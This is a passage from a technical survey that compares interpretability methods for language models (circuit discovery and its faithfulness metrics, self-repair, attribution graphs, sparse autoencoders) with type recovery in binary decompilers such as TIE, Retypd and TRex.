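Since the gates train together, this method can account for edges that matter only in combination. On a varied set of indirect-object sentences, it needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method to reach the same faithfulness. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, where circuits with 0.04% of the edges matched the full model at evaluating Boolean expressions, though that still leaves roughly 1,500 edges for a person to interpret.

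Search has become even more automated since then. *MechRL* (2026) describes a single pruning policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that finds circuits for twelve GPT-2 small behaviours and for one that was not used in training. But all these methods return a list of edges, which is more like a control-flow graph than like C code. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to learn what each head did. That step still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for automating it.

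### Small circuits and high scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare the search methods. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. Instead of scoring one circuit, they have each method produce circuits $C_k$ of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute two areas:

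$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The performance ratio, CPR, is higher for circuits that do the task well. The model distance, CMD, is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its flaws. For instance, GPT-2 small has "negative name movers", which lower the correct name's score. Leaving them out raises CPR, but a circuit needs them to match the model.

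The benchmark also includes a small model that its makers trained to implement a known circuit, so that they could score methods against ground truth. Some of the results for indirect objects are:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
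| Gradient estimate, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, contrasting prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, contrasting prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients did best on average across tasks. Exact patching should in principle beat its approximations, but it did much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone. The last column also ranks the methods differently from the first two. The gradient estimate with mean values was far from GPT-2 small's behaviour, yet it recovered the known circuit better than the version with contrasting prompts. These rankings don't contradict each other, because the columns come from different networks, but they are a reason not to treat a low distance as proof of having found the right edges.

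*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. A combination of four methods scored a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. A value above 1 means that the circuits typically favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. Exceeding the model in this way doesn't help to recover how it works, just as removing gotos that the programmer wrote on purpose doesn't help a decompiler recover the original program.

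Another team did well on CMD by discarding edges whose estimated effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. Their method scored 0.01 (lower is better) on identifying indirect objects in Llama-3.1 8B, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in the same model, where integrated gradients scored 0.14.

Circuit size is a proxy for understanding, much as goto counts were in decompilation. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the negative name movers and some other heads. The smaller circuit was about as faithful, so anyone who judged by size and faithfulness would have chosen it. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers knocked out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model. It should have lost about as much performance as the model, but it lost much more. The larger circuit passed this test when they chose the heads at random,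 but failed when they searched for the worst combination. The gap between circuit and model then reached 3.09, most of the original logit difference.

### How the ablation changes the circuit

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit with several reasonable methods. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and lower when they ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only those specified in the circuit's description. Ablating edges at specific positions, the method closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

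Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage, but computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so although the circuit matched the model on average, it did not match it on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer to explain the deeper problem. The compiler Tracr produced its weights from a known program, which outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". An attention head uses one edge only to get the positions of the characters. If a researcher ablates this edge with zeros, the head loses the positions and the program fails, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. If the researcher instead substitutes the activation from another input, the positions stay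 the same and the program still works, so the edge doesn't count.

Each circuit is correct for a different question. Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth but searched by substituting activations from other inputs, which made ACDC and two other algorithms appear to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the reference circuit and the search, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, provides several checks instead of one score, partly because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. Control-flow graphs don't have this problem because a jump in a binary exists regardless of how an analyst tests it.

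### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now copying "Mary" to the output. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. Before the knockout, four had behaved much like ordinary name movers, and the rest had done various other things.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this compensation after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it in several model families and on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes later components overcorrected.

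Backup heads resemble the duplicated code that compilers produce, such as the two calls to `refresh()` in the scheduler function, but deleting one of those calls doesn't change the other. Ablating a head appears to make its backup heads change what they do, so the measurement alters the circuit that the researcher wants to measure.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing new switches on when a component is deleted. Suppose a component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the earlier one adds. Deleting the earlier component removes the 10 but also ends the subtraction of 4, so the score falls by only 6. The later component has followed the same rule throughout, even though it appears to have repaired part of the damage.

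To test this, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of an early signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. If a later unit responds in proportion, its contribution to the answer should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the unit works against the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed such a line, and all seven worked against the signal.

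The results at intermediate strengths can't rule out another smooth curve, and the line stops fitting when the signal goes beyond full reversal. Still, the result suggests that backup heads are less like spare copies and more like negative terms in a longer sum. It may also help explain why scores depend on the ablation method, since zeros, averages and patched values each remove a different amount of signal. Under either account, a circuit search that keeps edges according to how much their removal hurts performance can discard an important component because other components offset its loss.

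### A trace or a program

A control-flow graph contains every path through a function, while a trace lists only the instructions that ran in one run of the program. Most circuits are closer to traces, because the researcher's choice of prompts determines which parts of the model count as unnecessary.

The `max` function shows how this can mislead. Suppose a researcher tests it only on pairs in which the first number is larger, and deletes instructions one at a time, starting from the end. Removing the copy that overwrites the answer changes nothing, and the conditional jump and the comparison can then be removed too. The two remaining instructions, out of five, return the first argument. This "circuit" is small and perfectly faithful on the test data, but it doesn't explain how `max` works, because it returns the wrong answer whenever the second number is larger.

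In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often real circuits have this fault. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the subject matter or the number of items, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested pairs of circuits on each other's prompts. Both circuits worked in only 43 of the 136 pairs, just one worked in 86, and neither worked in seven.

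In one task, the prompt lists the object in each box, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93, but the same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

Mixing tasks causes the opposite problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1 8B using prompts that were half box questions and half addition. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the separate circuits, even though each of those barely worked on the other task. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A decompiled program would show two procedures for two kinds of input as branches of an `if` statement. The mixed circuit merges them, and its high score doesn't show that there are two. Rai and colleagues therefore group prompts by which edges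 matter for them and search for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, not as proof of separate mechanisms.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's method for larger models explains one prompt at a time, so it has the same limits as a trace. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use features as the components instead of whole heads and layers. They first train a replacement model, in which an easier-to-read network imitates the original's MLP layers using a few active features at a time. The imitation is rough. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

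To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement by adding the difference between each MLP layer's real output and its imitation, and by fixing the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. The weight of each edge is how much one node contributes to another.

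The corrections appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. They represent computation that the features don't capture. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

When the method works, it reveals steps that a list of heads would not. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

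Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One of the main limitations is that the method fixes the attention patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how attention selected that earlier word. An execution trace would have a similar gap if it recorded every jump but none of the comparisons that determined them.

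Simplifying the graph can also make it less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues let each feature write to all later layers, which shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3 in one example. On a prompt about capitals, however, the graph with longer paths showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, an interaction that the shorter graph hides.

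More researchers can now test the method because Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides software that draws these graphs for popular open-weight models. But each graph applies to only one prompt. Its nodes are features at particular token positions, so adding a word to the prompt produces a different graph, much as a program's execution trace gets longer when a loop has more items to process.

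The fixed connections between features, which are the same for every prompt, would be the closest thing to a program. Ameisen and colleagues computed these but found most of them hard to interpret, because millions of features share the residual stream and two that are never active together can have a strong connection that is never used. The connections became readable when the researchers kept only the features active on two-digit addition. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for a sum ending in 5. These connections cover all 10,000 two-digit addition problems rather than a single one, but they omit those that run through attention.

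## Recovering variables and types from machine code

Circuits became easier to read when researchers built them from features, the counterpart of a program's variables. Decompiled code, too, is hard to follow until the decompiler has found the variables and worked out their types. Smith's slides for *BinSub* (2025) show Ghidra's output for a function that searches a linked list, in which each record holds the address of the next. The line that moves to the next record is `local_18 = (void **)local_18[5]`. Ghidra wrongly treats the record as an array of untyped pointers, so its fields appear as numbered entries. Trail of Bits' *Binary type inference in Ghidra* (2024) describes another error in such a function, where Ghidra gave the length of the search key a pointer type although the code never uses it as an address.

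### Finding the variables

Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011), in *TIE*, divide the work into two tasks, finding the variables and finding their types. With clearer names, their running example is:

```c
unsigned int last_index(char *text, unsigned int *len) {
    unsigned int last = 0;
    if (text)
        *len = strlen(text);
    if (*len)
        last = *len - 1;
    return last;
}
```

Without optimisation, a compiler for 32-bit x86 processors keeps these variables on the stack, a region of memory where each function call gets its own block. The register `ebp` holds a fixed address in the block. `text` is at `ebp+8`, `len` at `ebp+12` and `last` at `ebp-12`. Parameters have positive offsets and local variables have negative ones, so a decompiler can infer from the offsets that the function has two parameters and one local variable.

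Optimising compilers often reuse a register or stack slot once the program no longer needs the value in it, and the new value may have a different type. *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code* (Noonan, Loginov and Cok, 2016) gives an example in which a compiler overwrites a parameter with an unrelated local variable. Static single assignment form separates such uses, and TIE applies it to memory as well as registers, so one stack slot can have different types at different points in the function.

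Programs also compute some addresses while running. TIE estimates these with value-set analysis, which describes a set of numbers by its lowest value, its highest value and a fixed step. The set {0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10} fits this form exactly, but {1, 2, 4} becomes {1, 2, 3, 4}. The estimate covers every address the program could use, but it may include others it never uses, and these can make unrelated variables appear linked.

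### From instructions to types

TIE gives each value an unknown type and then collects constraints on that type from the instructions. If the program divides a value using signed division, the value must be a signed number. If the program loads memory from the address in a value, the value must be a pointer. The library function `strlen` takes a pointer to characters and returns an unsigned integer, so a call to it constrains the types of both its argument and its result.

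The possible types form a lattice, an ordering from general to specific. For 32-bit values it looks like this:

```text
any type
  32-bit value
    number
      signed integer
      unsigned integer
    pointer
conflict (more specific than all of the above)
```

A type $S$ is a subtype of a more general type $T$, written $S <: T$, if a program can use a value of type $S$ wherever it expects one of type $T$. "Conflict" marks values that the program uses in incompatible ways.

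Some instructions leave several possibilities open. The same `add` instruction can add two numbers or move a pointer along by some number of bytes. If the operands have types $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and the result has type $\tau$, the constraint is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(\tau_1 <: \gamma \,\wedge\, \tau_2 <: \gamma \,\wedge\, \gamma <: \tau \,\wedge\, \gamma <: \mathrm{num}) \\
\vee\;&(\tau_1 <: \mathrm{ptr}(\alpha) \,\wedge\, \tau_2 <: \mathrm{num} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{ptr}(\beta) <: \tau) \\
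\vee\;&(\tau_1 <: \mathrm{num} \,\wedge\, \tau_2 <: \mathrm{ptr}(\alpha) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{ptr}(\beta) <: \tau)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line covers two numbers, and the other two lines cover a pointer and a number in either order. The targets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may differ because adding 4 to a record's address can give the address of a different field.

In `last_index`, the call to `strlen` shows that `text` points to characters. The function stores the call's result at the address in `len`, so `len` points to an unsigned integer. It then subtracts 1 from that integer and stores the difference in `last`. From this, TIE infers that the type of `last` lies between "unsigned integer" and "32-bit value", and it reports both bounds. At the time, Hex-Rays gave both `len` and `last` the type `int`.

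An earlier system, REWARDS, analysed one run of the program at a time, so its results depended on the input. From a run in which `text` was a string, it inferred all three types correctly. From a run in which `text` was null, it inferred only that `len` was some kind of pointer, because the program never called `strlen`. Circuits that researchers find from a narrow set of prompts have the same weakness.

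Lee and colleagues call a result conservative if the source type lies within the two bounds, and they measure precision by how close together the bounds are. They need both measures because a tool could always be conservative by giving every variable the widest possible bounds. On 87 programs, TIE was both more conservative and up to 45% more precise than Hex-Rays and REWARDS.

### Constraints that run one way

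The simplest way to handle a copy is to require both values to have the same type, which is called unification. This fails even on a call like `f(0, NULL)`. A compiler usually sets one register to zero and passes it twice, first as an integer and then as a null pointer. Unification then gives the integer and the pointer the same type, and the mistake spreads to everything connected to either of them. Noonan and colleagues tried unification first and kept adding special rules to contain such errors.

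Their system, Retypd, uses subtyping instead, as TIE does. If the program copies `y` into `x`, then $Y <: X$, and nothing flows back from `x` to `y`. One-way constraints make pointers harder to handle, however. Consider three statements:

```c
p = q;
*p = x;
y = *q;
```

Both pointers hold the same address, so the value of `x` ends up in `y`, and the analysis should find that $X <: Y$. The first statement gives $Q <: P$. If the types that the pointers point to follow the same direction, information flows from `q`'s target to `p`'s, but this program needs the opposite. Reversing the direction would fix this program and break one that writes through `q` and reads through `p`. Retypd therefore gives each pointer two target types, one for storing and one for loading, and reverses the direction only for storing:

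$$X <: P_{\text{store}} <: Q_{\text{store}} <: Q_{\text{load}} <: Y$$

The first step comes from the write, the last comes from the read, and the second is $Q <: P$ reversed. The third is a general rule that a program can load whatever it has stored.

Retypd also handles polymorphic functions, which work with values of many types. The standard example is `malloc`, which returns a new block of memory for any purpose. If its result had a single type, every block it allocates would have to share that type. Retypd instead infers the type $\forall\tau.\ \mathrm{size\_t} \to \tau*$, meaning that `malloc` takes a size and returns a pointer to any type $\tau$, which can differ between calls.

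This power makes Retypd slow, because the time for a central step of its algorithm grows with the cube of the number of constraints. Smith's paper *BinSub* (2024) replaces it with a simpler method from research on functional programming languages. The method keeps two lists for each unknown type: the types that flow into it and the types that its uses require. It compares each new entry in one list with everything in the other and records any new constraints that follow.

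Smith's example is a loop over a linked list. The program loads a value from 4 bytes into a record and then uses that value as the address of the next record. The pointer's type therefore appears in its own list of requirements. BinSub gives the type a name, $\beta$, and in effect solves

$$\beta = \mathrm{ptr}\{0: \mathrm{int32},\ 4: \beta\}$$

This is the original list type, with a number at offset 0 and a pointer to another such record at offset 4.

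On 1,568 functions, BinSub took 0.024 seconds on average, compared with 1.51 seconds for angr's version of Retypd. The average distance from the source types was almost the same (1.67 and 1.68). The sample excludes functions on which either tool took more than a minute, so these results are weak evidence about the hardest cases.

### Learning from other programs

Constraints can show that a record holds a number and a pointer, but not that it represents a network address. Machine-learning systems can suggest such meanings by matching the code to similar code with known types. DIRTY (2022) is a transformer trained on open-source C projects. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025) reports that DIRTY can choose from the 48,888 types in its training data. ReSym (2024) combines fine-tuned language models with a logic-based reasoning system.

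XTRIDE, which Seidel, Thomas and Rieck (2026) present in *Practical Type Inference*, doesn't need a neural network. For each place where a variable occurs in the decompiled code, it takes the tokens on either side and searches for the same sequence in a database of code with known types. It uses windows of five sizes, from 2 to 48 tokens on each side, and scores each candidate type $t$ as

$$s(t) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i\, d_i$$

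The weight $w_i$ is larger for longer matches, and $f_i$ counts how often the match occurs with type $t$. The factor $d_i$ is smaller if the same tokens also occur with many other types. XTRIDE converts the score into an estimated probability that the type is correct and gives no answer if that probability is below a chosen threshold.

Seidel and colleagues compared XTRIDE with DIRTY and with STRIDE, the system it builds on, using a standard set of about 142,000 functions. The share of variables with exactly the right type was:

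| System | All functions | Functions seen in training | Unseen functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRTY | 75.8% | 89.9% | 56.4% |
| STRIDE | 85.06% | 98.53% | 65.51% |
| XTRIDE | 90.15% | 98.26% | 68.66% |

XTRIDE's accuracy falls by almost 30 percentage points on unseen functions. Its overall score is high largely because many test functions also appear in the training data, as happens when different programs include the same libraries. Seidel and colleagues say the method is for partly familiar code. On such code, it has the advantage that a correct match also supplies the original names of a record's fields.

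The limits were clearer in a test on common Linux programs, where XTRIDE had to identify which variables were records or pointers to records. It had an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of a tool's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. A version with a larger database that had also trained on a quarter of the functions in the test programs scored 0.81. Malware analysts can rarely count on a tool having trained on similar code, since malware authors have a reason to write code unlike anything in a training set.

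Learned predictions can also depend on details that don't affect the program's behaviour. Bosamiya and colleagues gave ReSym a linked-list function 100 times, with different random variable names each time. It found the right record type in 2% of the trials, and 62% of its answers didn't correspond to any valid C type. When they swapped the order of the record's two fields, it was right 32% of the time. The public version of ReSym was incomplete, so they had to write some missing parts, which may have affected the results.

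### Different types, identical code

Both constraint solvers and learned predictors usually aim to recover the types in the source. Bosamiya and colleagues argue that no tool can always succeed at this. Let $[S]$ be the binary compiled from source program $S$, and let $\gamma(S, v)$ be the source type of variable $v$, ignoring names. A perfect recovery tool $\zeta$ would satisfy

$$\zeta([S], v) = \gamma(S, v) \quad \text{for all } S \text{ and } v$$

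Suppose two programs $S_1$ and $S_2$ compile to the same binary but give $v$ different types. The tool receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the programs. One such pair therefore rules out a perfect tool.

Bosamiya and colleagues found such pairs using the GCC compiler at optimisation level O2. With new names, one of them is:

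```c
char *nth(char *text, size_t i) {
    return &text[i];
}

int64_t sum(int64_t a, int64_t b) {
    return a + b;
}
```

The first function returns the address of a character in a string, and the second adds two numbers. Each character takes one byte, so character `i` is at the string's address plus `i`. Both functions therefore add two 64-bit values and return the result. The instructions don't show whether the first argument is a pointer.

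Another pair differs in the size of the values:

```c
uint8_t flip_byte(uint8_t x) {
    return ~x;
}

int32_t flip_word(int32_t x) {
    return ~x;
}
```

The operator `~` flips every bit. The first function needs to flip only 8 bits, but its caller ignores the rest of the register that holds the result, so the compiler can flip 32 bits in both functions.

In a third pair, two separate integers on the stack produce the same code as a record with two integer fields. The fourth pair has a loop that adds 1 to a number $n$ times and a function that multiplies $n$ by 2. Both functions use the same types, so this pair doesn't support the argument about types.

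One objection is that these functions are isolated. If another part of the program passes a string to `nth`, the type of the first argument is clear. Bosamiya and colleagues reply that one could construct similar pairs of whole programs. That is enough for their proof, but it doesn't show how often real programs remain ambiguous once a tool has analyzed all the callers. A tool that is usually right could still be worth building, even though the proof rules out one that is always right. A binary may also have true source types that it doesn't determine, much as several algorithms can fit one network.

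### Types that record behaviour

Bosamiya and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call type reconstruction. In their experience, reverse engineers mainly want to know what a program does with each value, so a tool should produce types that fit the observed behaviour, whether or not the programmer wrote them.

The tool TRex uses structural types internally. A structural type lists the operations that the program performs on a value, the sizes in which it copies the value, what the value points to and what lies next to it in memory. If the program adds two 64-bit values, the structural type of each records that it supports 64-bit addition. Labelling one of them `int64_t` would imply that it isn't a pointer, which the addition doesn't establish, and labelling it "unknown, 64 bits" would discard the evidence of the addition.

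The analysis starts from lifted code in static single assignment form and goes through several steps:

1. Record the operations on each value, and merge the types of values that must match, such as the two sides of a comparison.
2. Find places where the program reads or writes at an offset from a pointer.
3. Use these offsets to group values into records and arrays.
4. Round each structural type up to ordinary C types.
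5. Name the records and print the result as C.

Bosamiya and colleagues tested TRex on a function that returns the number in the last record of a linked list. The structural type for its parameter is an 8-byte pointer to memory that holds a 4-byte value and, 8 bytes from the start, another pointer of the same type. TRex turned this into a C record that contains a pointer to its own type, as in the source. Its only error was making the number unsigned instead of signed, which makes no difference to this function. Ghidra, Hex-Rays and Binary Ninja all reported a pointer to a 4-byte value instead of a record.

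The fourth step is necessary because a full list of operations would be unreadable. If a program adds, subtracts and divides a 32-bit signed value, TRex assumes that it could multiply the value too and calls it `int32_t`. More precisely, it looks for the smallest set of basic C types that together support every observed operation:

$$\min_x \sum_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \ge b, \qquad x_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

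Here $b$ marks the observed operations, each column of $A$ marks those that one C type supports, and $x$ selects the types. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. TRex starts with all the basic types and repeatedly drops the unneeded type that supports the most operations. This doesn't guarantee the smallest set, but Bosamiya and colleagues found that it works well for C.

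Before TRex, Retypd also delayed C types until the end, using richer types internally and converting them to C with rules of thumb. TRex is cruder than Retypd in how it handles copies. It treats a copy as making two types equal, the approach that Noonan and colleagues gave up. It could therefore confuse an integer with a pointer in the `f(0, NULL)` example, though analysing each function separately limits how far the mistake could spread.

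### TRex against Ghidra and ReSym

Bosamiya and colleagues tested the tools on 108 programs from GNU Coreutils and 17 from SPEC CPU 2006, a set of performance benchmarks. They told each tool where the variables were and how large they were, so the test covered types but not the search for variables. By their own scoring method, TRex did better than Ghidra on 123 of the 125 binaries. They also calculated F1 scores, counting a type as correct only if it was the same as the source type apart from names:

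| Tool | F1, Coreutils | F1, SPEC |
|---|---|---|
| TRex | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| ReSym | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Ghidra | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Bosamiya and colleagues put little trust in these F1 scores, even though TRex has the highest, because the scores measure how well a tool recovers source types, which they consider impossible. F1 also treats every error as equally bad. If the source type is `float *`, `int *` and `char` both count as wrong, but `int *` at least tells the reader that the value is a pointer.

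Scores in different papers are also hard to compare because researchers define a correct type differently. OSPREY (2021), another constraint-based tool, appears to count any 4-byte basic type as correct, even an `int` in place of a `float`. When Bosamiya and colleagues required an exact match on the same binaries, Ghidra's F1 score was about a tenth of the figure in the OSPREY paper.

Their own method gives partial credit. It compares the recovered type with the source type on a series of questions, ordered by how much a wrong answer would frustrate a reverse engineer. The first question is whether the value is a pointer, and scoring stops at the first disagreement. If the source type is `uint64_t`, then `char *` scores 1, `double` scores 4, `int64_t` scores 5 and the correct answer scores 6. They ordered the questions from experience, but the tools ranked the same under five random reorderings.

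| Tool | Mean score, Coreutils | Mean score, SPEC |
|---|---|---|
| TRex | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Ghidra | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Size only, no type information | 2.58 | 2.71 |

By this measure, TRex's lead over Ghidra is smaller. ReSym at first scored below the size-only baseline, mainly because many of its answers couldn't be matched to variables in the binary. When every tool received the baseline answer for any variable it left without a type, ReSym scored close to TRex on Coreutils (3.68 against 3.82) and slightly higher than it on SPEC (3.99 against 3.95).

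Optimisation also affects TRex less than it affects Ghidra. TRex's mean score on Coreutils was 3.50 without optimisation and 3.53 at the highest level, while Ghidra's fell from 2.99 to 2.19. Bosamiya and colleagues suggest that this is because structural types describe what the program does, which optimisation preserves even though it changes the instructions.

However, the new score still measures agreement with the source types. TRex loses points for a type that fits everything the program does but differs from the programmer's choice, as it would for the unsigned number in the linked list. A direct test of type reconstruction would check whether the types fit the program's behaviour or help people understand the program.

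## Recovering features from activations

The type-recovery tool TIE starts its search for variables at fixed distances from the address in `ebp`. Activations have no such reference point, because the residual stream can be rotated without changing a model's output. A feature may therefore lie along any direction, and nothing marks the boundaries between features.

MLP neurons are different because the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ to two neurons into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The rotation changes the result, so the computation treats each neuron as a separate slot. But a slot can hold several unrelated things, and for years most interpretability researchers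 believed that neurons did.

### Three features in two dimensions

Their usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

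The network stores features with strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3$ as the single vector $x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3$. To read feature 1 back, it takes the dot product of $x$ with $d_1$ and applies ReLU. The dot product of any two different directions is $-\tfrac12$, so the reading is $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3)$. The last two terms are interference. With each active feature at strength 1, the results are:

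| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | Readings after ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$ | $1, 0, 0$ | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$ | $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(0, 0)$ | $0, 0, 0$ | $0, 0, 0$ | 3 |

Interference does no harm until two features occur together. If each is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected error is

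$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + p^3 \cdot 3 = \tfrac32\,(p^2 + p^3)$$

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, for an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, that error is 0.05, compared with about 0.004 for superposition. Superposition is therefore much better when features are rare, and it remains the better choice until $p$ reaches about 0.46.

The second row of the table also shows why superposition is hard to undo. The vector $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ has length 1 and lies halfway between $d_1$ and $d_2$. Someone who sees only activations can't tell whether the network has stored features 1 and 2 together or a fourth feature with its own direction. The functions `nth` and `sum` posed the same problem because two different sources compiled to the same binary.

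### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations to pull overlapping features apart. For an activation vector $x$, it computes strengths $f_i$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

In the basic version, training adjusts the encoder matrix $W_e$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to minimise the average of

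$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second penalises total strength, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few features. The directions have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The SAE produces a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activations have dimensions, and a short list of active directions for each token. It leaves these directions unlabeled, so researchers or language models label each one after looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which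 was which found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. Olah wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024 that superposition would have been the field's most important open problem a year earlier, but that researchers had since made very significant progress on it.

The penalty resolves the ambiguity in the toy example, because describing $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ as features 1 and 2 at full strength adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, while using a fourth direction halfway between them adds only $\lambda$. If the pair is common enough and the dictionary has room, training favours a separate unit for the pair, whether or not the network has one.

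### Transcoders and pieces of weight

An SAE describes activations at one place and leaves the computation that produced them unexplained. A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

$$\Big\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - c - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Each unit in a transcoder detects one pattern in the input and writes one direction to the output, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. Anthropic's attribution graphs use replacement models built from transcoders whose units write to several layers.

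Other researchers decompose the weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Piece $c$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in the input and outputs that amount of $u_c$. For every input, an auxiliary network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, then penalises high importances and changes in the model's output. A piece can therefore have an importance near zero only if the model works with any amount of it missing. The pieces must also add up to the original weights, leaving no large remainder.

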